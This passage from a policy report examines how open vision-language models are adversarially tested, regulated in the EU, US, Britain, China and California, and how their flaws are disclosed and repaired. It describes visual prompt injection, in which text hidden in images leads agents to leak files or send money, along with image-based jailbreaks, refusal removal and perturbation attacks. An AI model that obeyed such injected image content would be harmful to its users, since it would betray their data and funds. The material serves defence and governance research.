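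**Companies pay into a common fund, and someone else picks the tester.** This proposal goes furthest in separating payment from control. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary fund that the leading AI companies would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would get started. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund, modelled on the fees American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their medicines.

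In their design, one body decides which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator collects the money and assigns the work. Evaluators bid with written plans, and a committee compares prices only among plans that are technically good enough. A developer may object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but may not choose a friendlier one. The evaluator earns the same however many flaws it finds, which deals with both the hired tester's bias and Enkrypt's. Part of the fund is reserved for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block that spending.

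The fund need not be large. If it paid for 15 full reviews a year at $200,000 each and 100 automated checks of small models at $2,000 each, it would need $3.2 million a year, or $320,000 from each of ten large companies.

There are serious objections to the fund. A voluntary fund lasts only as long as companies choose to pay into it, and a compulsory one needs a law that binds the developer, which an American law might not do in Moonshot's case. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many of the necessary institutions do not exist yet. All four work for organisations that do evaluations or are close to those that do, so they too have an interest in how much evaluation takes place. The fund alone also gives nobody the power to delay a release, because its evaluators supply evidence and regulators and courts decide what to do with it.

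Their rules on publication would also need to change for open weights. Under those rules, the developer and the oversight body would see the full findings, deployers would receive the parts relevant to them, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Nobody knows who all the deployers of an open model are, so the public statement would need enough detail for an unknown insurer to act on, without explaining how to repeat the attacks.

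The university group would benefit from this. Fees would rise with company size, so the group could pay nothing. Kalkar and colleagues would require an outside review only where the use is risky enough, so the obligation might fall on the first hospital to rely on the form reader rather than on the group that published it. The fund would also award grants for new test methods, and a team with expertise in handwriting could apply for one.

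**The depth of the review depends on how risky the model is.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out several levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, so readers can tell how thorough an audit was. The same approach suits vision-language models and can be combined with the fund. Every developer would publish the result of a standard automated image test in a fixed format, and the fund would assign an outside reviewer to examine the riskiest models, such as those meant to operate computers, before the weights are released.

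Under that arrangement, the university group runs the standard test and publishes its scores with a plain note that no outsider has checked them. If the group later decides to advertise the model as an agent that can log in to a hospital's systems and file the forms itself, it has to wait for an assigned reviewer, and the fund pays for the review.

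## What laws and government programmes require

As of December 2026, most developers of open vision-language models have no legal duty to let anyone test a model by attacking it before release. The main exception is in the European Union, which requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. The United States and Britain rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. China checks public services mainly for forbidden content, and California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A common fund to assign and pay reviewers is only a proposal.

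### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and another for the products that companies build with them. The model rules apply to the "provider", which is whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever they are based.

Offering a model through an API or as downloadable weights counts as placing it on the market. If Europeans could use Kimi K3.1 Pro's API on 23 October, Moonshot's duties began that day rather than on 4 November, when it released the weights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model usually counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own product and sells that product.

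The lower tier of the AI Act covers all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to a table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), providers of free open-source models can skip the technical documentation and the information for firms that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. None of these duties involves testing the model by attacking it.

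To qualify for the lighter rules for open-source models, a model needs an open-source licence as well as published weights. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a licence is not open-source if it limits use to research or requires some users to get a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from certain businesses that sell access to the model, so K3 probably doesn't qualify.

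The EU AI Act's lighter rules for open models also stop applying when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models, for example to public health or security, that could spread widely through the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and a provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

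Outsiders can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time. Its base model, Kimi K2, trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens, and K2.5 trained on roughly 15 trillion more:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴

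On this estimate, a model with a trillion parameters is at 59 per cent of the threshold. The true figure is higher, because the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and other extras, but K2.5 may well still fall below the upper tier. K3.1 Pro is very likely above the threshold, because it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time and would reach it after 16 trillion tokens, about half of what K2.5 trained on.

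The threshold of 10²⁵ training operations exempts nearly all small models, and exempting them makes less sense for image attacks than for hacking. An 8-billion-parameter model such as Molmo 3 would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

### The duty to attack the model

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Open models are not exempt. The article does not list the attacks a provider must try or require an outsider to carry them out.

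The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail to the legal requirements. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must test with at least the skill of a realistic misuser, and report to the Commission's AI Office around the time they put the model on the market.

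The Code also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory does not need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search.

The second exception is practical because few organisations can test a frontier model, but it gives companies little reason to help create more such organisations. Signatories also still choose and pay their evaluators. On the four questions about independence, the Code improves on self-testing mainly by bringing in an outside evaluator.

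A company that does not sign the Code still has the duty. *Article 55* requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless it follows an official European standard. Moonshot could therefore design its own adversarial tests for K3.1 Pro, but would have to defend them if the Commission asked.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Mistral's two Pixtral models, which Enkrypt had tested by May 2025.

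### When a modifier becomes a provider

Thousands of people retrain open models, and the Act would be unworkable if they all had the same duties as Google or Moonshot. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model therefore becomes the provider of the new version only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

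Suppose a hospital retrains the larger Molmo 3 on 200,000 scans, and each scan with its report comes to 5,000 tokens. That makes a billion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹

This is about 700 times below the lower of the two fallback thresholds, so the hospital is not a provider of a general-purpose model. Very few modifiers will be. Anyone who exceeds the threshold when modifying an ordinary model has to document only the modification.

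The rule measures how much computation a modifier used, which has little to do with how much damage the modification did. In the Qwen2-VL experiment, retraining on 205,000 ordinary examples severely weakened the model's refusals. Assuming a thousand tokens per example, this used less than a thousandth of the lower computation threshold. Deliberately removing a model's refusals can take even less. The original provider's adversarial test results no longer apply to a model modified in this way, and the model rules do not require anyone to repeat the tests.

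A better trigger would be what the modifier changed. A modifier that retrained the language model or the encoder and published the result could rerun the original model's refusal tests and report any differences.

### What Brussels can enforce

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines.

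The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall could remove an open model from official pages and hosting services but not from private machines, so the Commission's strongest power over these models works best before release. However, the Act does not require providers to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

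On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents.

The evaluation unit has few people for the work, with 36 staff according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

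Open models are easier to check than closed ones. Anyone can read the number of parameters from the files, and developers often publish the number of training tokens, so an official can repeat the calculation for K2.5 in a minute. The AI Office can also download an open model and attack it without asking the developer. With a closed model, it has to request both the figures and access.

In July, the EU also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment left Article 55 in operation, as the AI Office's August questions show. It mainly affected security testing by delaying the rules for high-risk products.

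### High-risk products and adversarial images

The Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples only in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err, such as a scan altered to hide a tumour. Article 9 requires testing before the product goes into use, so a provider would struggle to show that its measures work without trying some attacks.

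These rules apply to the whole product, which is appropriate for visual prompt injection because the damage depends on what the model's answers can trigger. The rules are not yet in force. The Omnibus postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as some medical devices.

Supervision will also be uneven. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone oversees a system when the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A national authority will usually oversee a product that a hospital or start-up builds on somebody else's open model. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would be their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

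Some deployers will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The assessment could lead a hospital to consider who a wrong answer would harm, but it does not test the system's security.

### The American order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a review that companies can choose to join. It covers only their models' hacking ability. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

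A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. If those partners then get their own period of early access, the government may get access to a model well over a month before the public does.

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president couldn't have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing law or a new law from Congress.

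Events that same month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both concluded that the United States now had de facto licensing, although the two think tanks often disagree.

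That kind of pressure would achieve much less against an open model after release, because nobody could withdraw it.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses risks to national security, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. It excludes open models and specifies that nothing in it should restrict them after release. During the review, developers would keep a covered model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it.

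The exclusion was in doubt almost immediately. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relaying a report by WIRED, described a plan to include open models once they match the best closed models.

It isn't clear whether the administration carried out that plan. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers. Even if it now includes open models, its effect depends heavily on the wording. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. A rule for open models "at frontier level" might never cover it, because each new closed model moves the frontier.

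Officials have defended the secrecy by saying that it protects national security and that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is sensible because publishing the test questions could help developers train for them or show criminals what to look for, while publishing the procedure would mainly help developers plan. Small developers lose most from the secrecy, since Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

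In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

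Adding an assessor would take time, but it would provide a second opinion without making the tests public. The centres would still get most of their income from the government, so they would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. The proposal also leaves the subject of the review unchanged, so a model could pass every classified hacking test and still obey an instruction written in the corner of an invoice.

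### Agreements and auditors

Separately from the order, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI has also tested open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It has no such agreement with their Chinese developers, so it has to use the hosted service or wait for the weights to be released.

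On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a first review by an independent board committee by then.

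All the signatories except Anthropic have published open models, so the auditors could in principle examine those. But the pledges are voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The dates also aren't tied to model releases, so an auditor could start in December, after three models had been released unaudited, and still be on schedule.

### Britain, China and California

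Britain's AISI tests models that developers agree to share and open models that it can download. Its access to American models depends partly on the US government. In October, the Trump administration stopped asking developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. American companies can now share models early again, but they do not have to, and the episode shows that another government can easily interrupt a voluntary arrangement. Britain's new law on authorised testers may make some reviews legal, but it does not require any.

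China has the most direct requirement for a check before launch. Under its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. This clearly covers general chatbots such as Moonshot's Kimi app. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a government veto over the AI products that Chinese citizens can use.

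Under official guidance from February 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, infringement of people's rights and politically forbidden content. At least 90 per cent of the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable, so a service can pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That standard may be reasonable for ordinary users, but it would be very lenient if the questions came from an attacker, who needs only one that works.

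The Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to that public, so publishing weights for foreigners does not in itself trigger a security assessment. Moonshot's app has to pass one, but an insurer in Munich that downloads the weights gets the model without the app's filters, and the app may have needed those filters to pass.

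California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release. If the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

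The Californian law doesn't exempt open models, but few will reach its threshold soon. K3.1 Pro would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, five times as many as K2.5 used. The law also requires disclosure rather than outside testing, so a large company could comply by stating that no outside evaluator took part, though buyers could then ask why.

### Four models under the same rules

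This example uses four vision-language models in December 2026. The first is a 7-billion-parameter model that a university trains from scratch and publishes under a free licence. The second is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter Chinese open model. The third is a version of Molmo 3 that a hospital in the EU has retrained and uses internally. The fourth is a closed frontier model that an American company offers to customers worldwide.

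| Rules | University's model | Kimi K2.5 | Hospital's variant | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Copyright policy and training summary, if it is large enough | At least the same two duties; adversarial testing if above 10²⁵ operations or designated | None for the hospital | Adversarial testing; outside evaluators if the company signed the Code |
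| EU rules for high-risk products | Only for a product that uses it, from 2027 or 2028 | Only for a product that uses it, from 2027 or 2028 | From 2027 or 2028, if the use is high-risk | Only for a product that uses it, from 2027 or 2028 |
| US federal review | None known | None known | None | Voluntary access |
| British review | None required | None required | None required | Voluntary access |
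| Chinese security assessment | Only for a public service in China | For Moonshot's public service | None | Only for a public service in China |
| Californian law | None | None | None | Published framework and risk report |

The university is also close to the threshold of 10²³ operations, above which the Commission's guidelines treat a model that produces text as general-purpose. Training on two trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. Training on 2.5 trillion would exceed it, and the university would then have to produce the copyright policy and the summary. Neither document would show whether a harmful request presented as an image gets past the model's refusals.

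K2.5 is the hardest case, because a modest error in the compute estimate could change whether Moonshot was required to do adversarial testing on it. The Commission could settle the question by designating the model, but that would do little good now, because Moonshot has retired its hosted version and designation would not change the copies people have already downloaded.

The hospital's obligations depend on how it uses the model. If staff use it to sort old scans into folders, no rule in the table requires a test. If it ranks emergency patients for treatment, that use is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and from December 2027 the hospital will have to deal with adversarial inputs. If the model is part of a medical device that an outside body has to certify, the requirement applies from August 2028. Until those dates, other medical and data protection law applies, but the AI Act does not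 give patients a right to a model that someone has tested against attacks.

Closed models face the most rules, even though their owners can repair them after release. This is partly because closed models are still the most capable. The EU and Californian rules would apply equally to an open model of the same size, but the American framework, as Axios described it in August, excluded models because they were open.

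### Whether any of this requires an image test

As of December 2026, none of these rules expressly requires a developer to test a vision-language model with image attacks before release. Article 55 comes closest, but how far it applies depends on the attack.

There is a good argument that the duty to look for systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods requires providers to test for jailbreaks that use images. Help with building a biological weapon is one of those risks, and if a model accepts pictures, a criminal can photograph the request instead of typing it. OpenRT's results show that some models refuse typed requests far more reliably than requests in pictures, while for others the reverse is true. Tests that covered only typed requests would therefore leave image requests unchecked and would be hard to describe as state of the art.

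The argument is weaker for injections. When a poisoned advert makes an agent send money to a stranger, the victim is one user, and fraud against individual users is not among the Code's four risks. A provider could reasonably leave that risk to the agent's makers. But one advert can reach every agent that visits the page, and the Act defines systemic risk partly by how widely harm can spread. The Commission could settle the question by stating that adversarial testing of models that operate computers must include hostile screenshots.

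A misread photograph is almost never a systemic risk, so only the Act's high-risk rules are likely to apply to it, and whether they do depends on how a customer uses the model. These rules will protect some patients, but they will do little for an insurer that pays for car repairs based on policyholders' photos, because the high-risk list includes insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies.

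## What developers and evaluators owe when they find a flaw

Suppose a tester finds a way to alter a photo of a car so that an insurer's model reports a dent that isn't there. The EU's AI Act does not specify whom the tester should warn, and the insurer may not know who developed the image encoder in its model. What happens next depends mostly on custom. Software security has well-established customs for handling newly found flaws, and people who test AI models have borrowed some of them.

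### How disclosure works for software

A researcher might find a bug in a photo app that lets an attacker run code on the phone with a malformed picture. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the bug privately to the app's maker, and the two agree to delay publication until a set date. The company reproduces the bug and writes a patch. On the agreed date, it releases the patch and the researcher publishes the details. If many apps share the faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contacts all the companies, so that one company's announcement does not expose the others' customers.

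The bug usually receives an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), identifiers let different parties discuss a flaw and be confident they mean the same one. A hospital's security software can then use the identifier to look up which of the hospital's programs have the bug and which version fixes it.

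In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee trace these practices back 30 years and argue that models need a modified version. A programmer can point to the faulty lines in a photo app's code, but a model's tendency to misread altered photos comes from millions or billions of parameters acting together. The developer may therefore have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already listed what "patching" means for AI as an open question.

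Some companies will be slow to adopt the retrained version, and copies people already downloaded will not change. Publishers of encoders also often don't know which products contain them. Suppose 1,000 products use a flawed encoder and 30 of them switch to a repaired one each week. If the tester publishes after 13 weeks, 610 products will still have the flaw. Waiting for the rest would take about five more months, even if every owner eventually switched.

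### When a weakness is a vulnerability

The CVE catalogue has traditionally reserved "vulnerability" for weaknesses that let an attacker read private data, corrupt data or stop a system from working. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts the CERT Coordination Center's wider definition, which covers any condition that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. For models, Cattell and colleagues prefer "flaw", by which they mean unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits.

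The table applies these ideas to some familiar cases.

| Case | Flaw in the model? | Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|
| A model misreads a number plate in a blurred photo | Only if it errs more often than its developer stated | No, because nobody is attacking |
| Invisible changes to a photo make an insurer's model report a dent | Yes | Yes, because a fraudster can corrupt the insurer's records |
| Small print on an invoice makes an agent forward private files | Yes | Yes, because data leaks |
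| A user jailbreaks a hosted model to get help with forgery | Yes | Disputed: it violates the developer's policy but damages nobody's system directly |
| Someone removes the refusals from a private copy | No | No, because the owner may change the copy |
| A model writes working attack code for a user | Only if the developer meant to prevent it | No, though other people's systems are in danger |

The same flaw can have a different label in a different product. The altered photo is a vulnerability in a claims system, but in a private album it produces a silly caption. Hacking ability, in the last row, is labeled "not a vulnerability" but may do more damage than anything else in the table.

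A vulnerability can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary mistake. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some emails. A report of one missed email, or even of thousands, may lead only to an update of the training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is far more valuable. Likewise, a method that makes a model misread almost any photo in a way the attacker chooses is a vulnerability, while one misread photo is just an error. To show the difference, the tester has to give the attack's success rate alongside the model's error rate on unaltered photos.

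### Whether CVE accepts models

Spring and colleagues, all at the institute that runs the CERT Coordination Center, examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their main example was a notice the center had already published without a CVE identifier. In it, the center warned that attackers can cause arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step.

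They thought the weakness qualified under the catalogue's rules at the time. But the rules also required a single identifier for a method that cannot be used securely, so one entry would have covered practically every modern neural network. The weakness scored the maximum of 10.0 on the usual severity scale, because a "reasonable worst case" for a method used everywhere includes crashing a self-driving car, but they suspected that the scale was at fault.

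Several of them thought such a weakness belonged in a list of general categories instead. CWE-1039 already covers recognition systems that mishandle adversarial changes to their input. That seems the better place for it, because an identifier shared by every image model would not help a hospital choose which one to replace.

Whether a specific flaw in a named model belongs in the CVE catalogue is harder to decide. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the catalogue's definition. NVIDIA benefits from this position because it publishes models that would otherwise receive some entries. However, according to CVE Board minutes, a working group that drafted guidance for the catalogue took a similar view, emphasising that most issues arise in applications of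 AI models, not in the models themselves. OpenAI can assign identifiers for its own products and does so for technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025).

An agent that leaks files after reading a poisoned screenshot has a good chance of getting a CVE identifier because it is a product with a maker and a version number, but the model's general tendency to obey text in images probably won't get one. By 2024, Cattell and colleagues could name only two entries for machine learning. One concerned an email security system whose scores let attackers build a copycat model, and the other concerned a flaw that let attackers run code through a language model. AI entries are hard to count in the catalogue, so Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort entries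 from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and everything else.

Spring and colleagues explain that American rules require federal agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those with CVE identifiers. Commercial scanners also work from these identifiers. If models are left out of the CVE system, their flaws may therefore never appear on a security team's task list.

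Letting every flaw into the catalogue would be worse. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that developers are struggling with a flood of vulnerability reports, some of them completely wrong. GitHub alone had already published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 when the article appeared. If every successful jailbreak earned an entry, the catalogue would become useless to the hospital. A reasonable rule would admit a model flaw when it affects a named version, others can reproduce it, and a product's owner can act on it, for example by switching to a repaired encoder.

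### What the developer owes

A developer's first duty is to give people somewhere to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned AI. Companies that provide models did better, with 8 per cent lacking a channel.

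Companies that have a reporting channel don't always accept reports about their models' behaviour. Among the policies that took a position on each, ten of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection and four of five accepted adversarial examples, but only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks. Google explained that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason is partly fair, since the user is rarely the victim, but it ignores the people whom the user might harm. The second justifies not promising a repair, but it is a poor reason to refuse reports, because a developer that cannot repair a weakness can still warn others about it.

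*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that, without settled norms for disclosure, organisations may avoid learning about vulnerabilities in their AI systems and spend too little on looking for them. A company that has received a report can no longer claim it didn't know about the flaw when a customer loses money. Rules requiring every developer to accept reports would remove the advantage of having no way to receive them.

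The developer then has to confirm or reject the report within a stated time. After Enkrypt AI's test, Mistral promised to examine the results, but such a promise leaves customers waiting unless a conclusion follows. Of the policies that mention AI, 65 per cent commit to a timeline or other standard of service, compared with 31 per cent of those that do not.

Five companies excluded some AI flaws because they were hard to reproduce. Meta, for example, excluded those that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is too strict for models. Suppose an altered photo triggers a flaw one time in five. A developer that tries it once will see nothing 80 per cent of the time, and needs 14 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The tester should state how many tries the attack took, and the developer should make at least enough tries to test the claim.

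Once the developer has confirmed the flaw, it can offer a fix or a mitigation. In software, a fix removes the faulty code, while a mitigation makes the flaw harder to exploit or limits the damage. For a model, a fix might be a retrained encoder, and a mitigation might be a filter or advice not to let the model approve payments. The developer should say which it is offering, because a customer who mistakes a filter for a fix may later switch the filter off to save money.

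Modifiers and deployers also need to know about the flaw. The developer can write directly to the main hosting companies and its paying customers. For everyone else, it can put a dated warning at the top of the model's download page, with a list of the affected versions and instructions for checking a retrained copy. A modifier that receives the warning owes its own users the same warning, because the original developer cannot reach them.

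A developer that finds a flaw before release has to decide whether to release the model at all. A warning can be enough if the model misreads images or is vulnerable to prompt injection, because deployers who read it can protect themselves and their users. Warnings do much less to prevent harm from misuse. If a model is unusually good at breaking into company networks, telling its users so does not protect the companies they might attack. The case for delaying or cancelling a release is therefore strongest when the people at risk will never see the warning.

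### What repairs achieve and what they cost

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, showed that someone could repair an encoder without retraining the products built on it. They started from CLIP, which LLaVA and other models of the time used unchanged. For each training image x, they searched for the altered version z that moved the encoder's output furthest from the original, and then adjusted the encoder to shrink that distance:

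loss = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the repaired one. The formula makes the repaired encoder produce similar outputs for an altered photo and the clean one, and keeps its output for the clean photo close to the original encoder's. LLaVA had been trained on the original encoder's output, so it could use the repaired encoder with no further training. The repair took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train CLIP.

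The table gives LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages. The attacks were white-box, either untargeted or aimed at wrong answers, and could change each pixel value by at most 2 or 4 out of 255.

| Encoder | Clean images | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
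| Repaired with a budget of 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Repaired with a budget of 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The original model failed almost completely under changes that people can't see. The stronger repair restored a good part of its performance, but an attacker with a budget of 4 could still reduce the score by more than half. Schlarmann and colleagues had more success against attacks that try to make the model produce a particular sentence. They report that only the encoders trained with a budget of 4 fully resisted these attacks when the changes were invisible.

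The repair reduced accuracy on clean images most where the model had to read text. On a test of questions about text in photos, the stronger repair lowered LLaVA's score from 37.1 to 27.6, or by about a quarter. An insurer that uses the model to read invoices might reasonably reject the repair and check large payments by hand instead. The repair also does not protect against instructions printed in readable letters, since a sound encoder is supposed to read those.

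Papers on more recent defences report much better results, though on an easier task. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and adds small networks around them. One network uses the text of the possible labels to clean up the image's vector, and another uses the image to adjust the text. The system also averages its answer over 32 randomly altered views of each image. The table shows the paper's results for labelling ImageNet photos, with a pixel budget of 1 out of 255. Test-Time Counterattack is a 2025 defence that adds its own changes to a suspicious image to cancel the attacker's.

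| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| Robust CLIP's method | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| Test-Time Counterattack | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 66.0% | 58.4% |

The defence improved accuracy on clean images, but its added networks had trained on ImageNet, which helps explain the gain. On photos of pets, which they had not trained on, clean accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.0 per cent. The attack's budget was a quarter of the larger one used against LLaVA, and it ran for only ten steps, so a longer attack might do better. The system also picks from a fixed list of labels, so a developer whose model writes free answers about any photo could not use it without changes.

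Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers had quickly broken most advice on defending these systems. A developer that announces a repair should therefore state which attacks it tested, how large the image changes were, and how much the repair reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, so that customers can judge the repair.

### Whom the tester should tell, and when

Researchers who attack models have often told nobody before publishing, a practice Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". This made some sense when they were studying a general method like gradient descent, which has no owner to notify, but it makes less sense for a named model whose developer can be reached.

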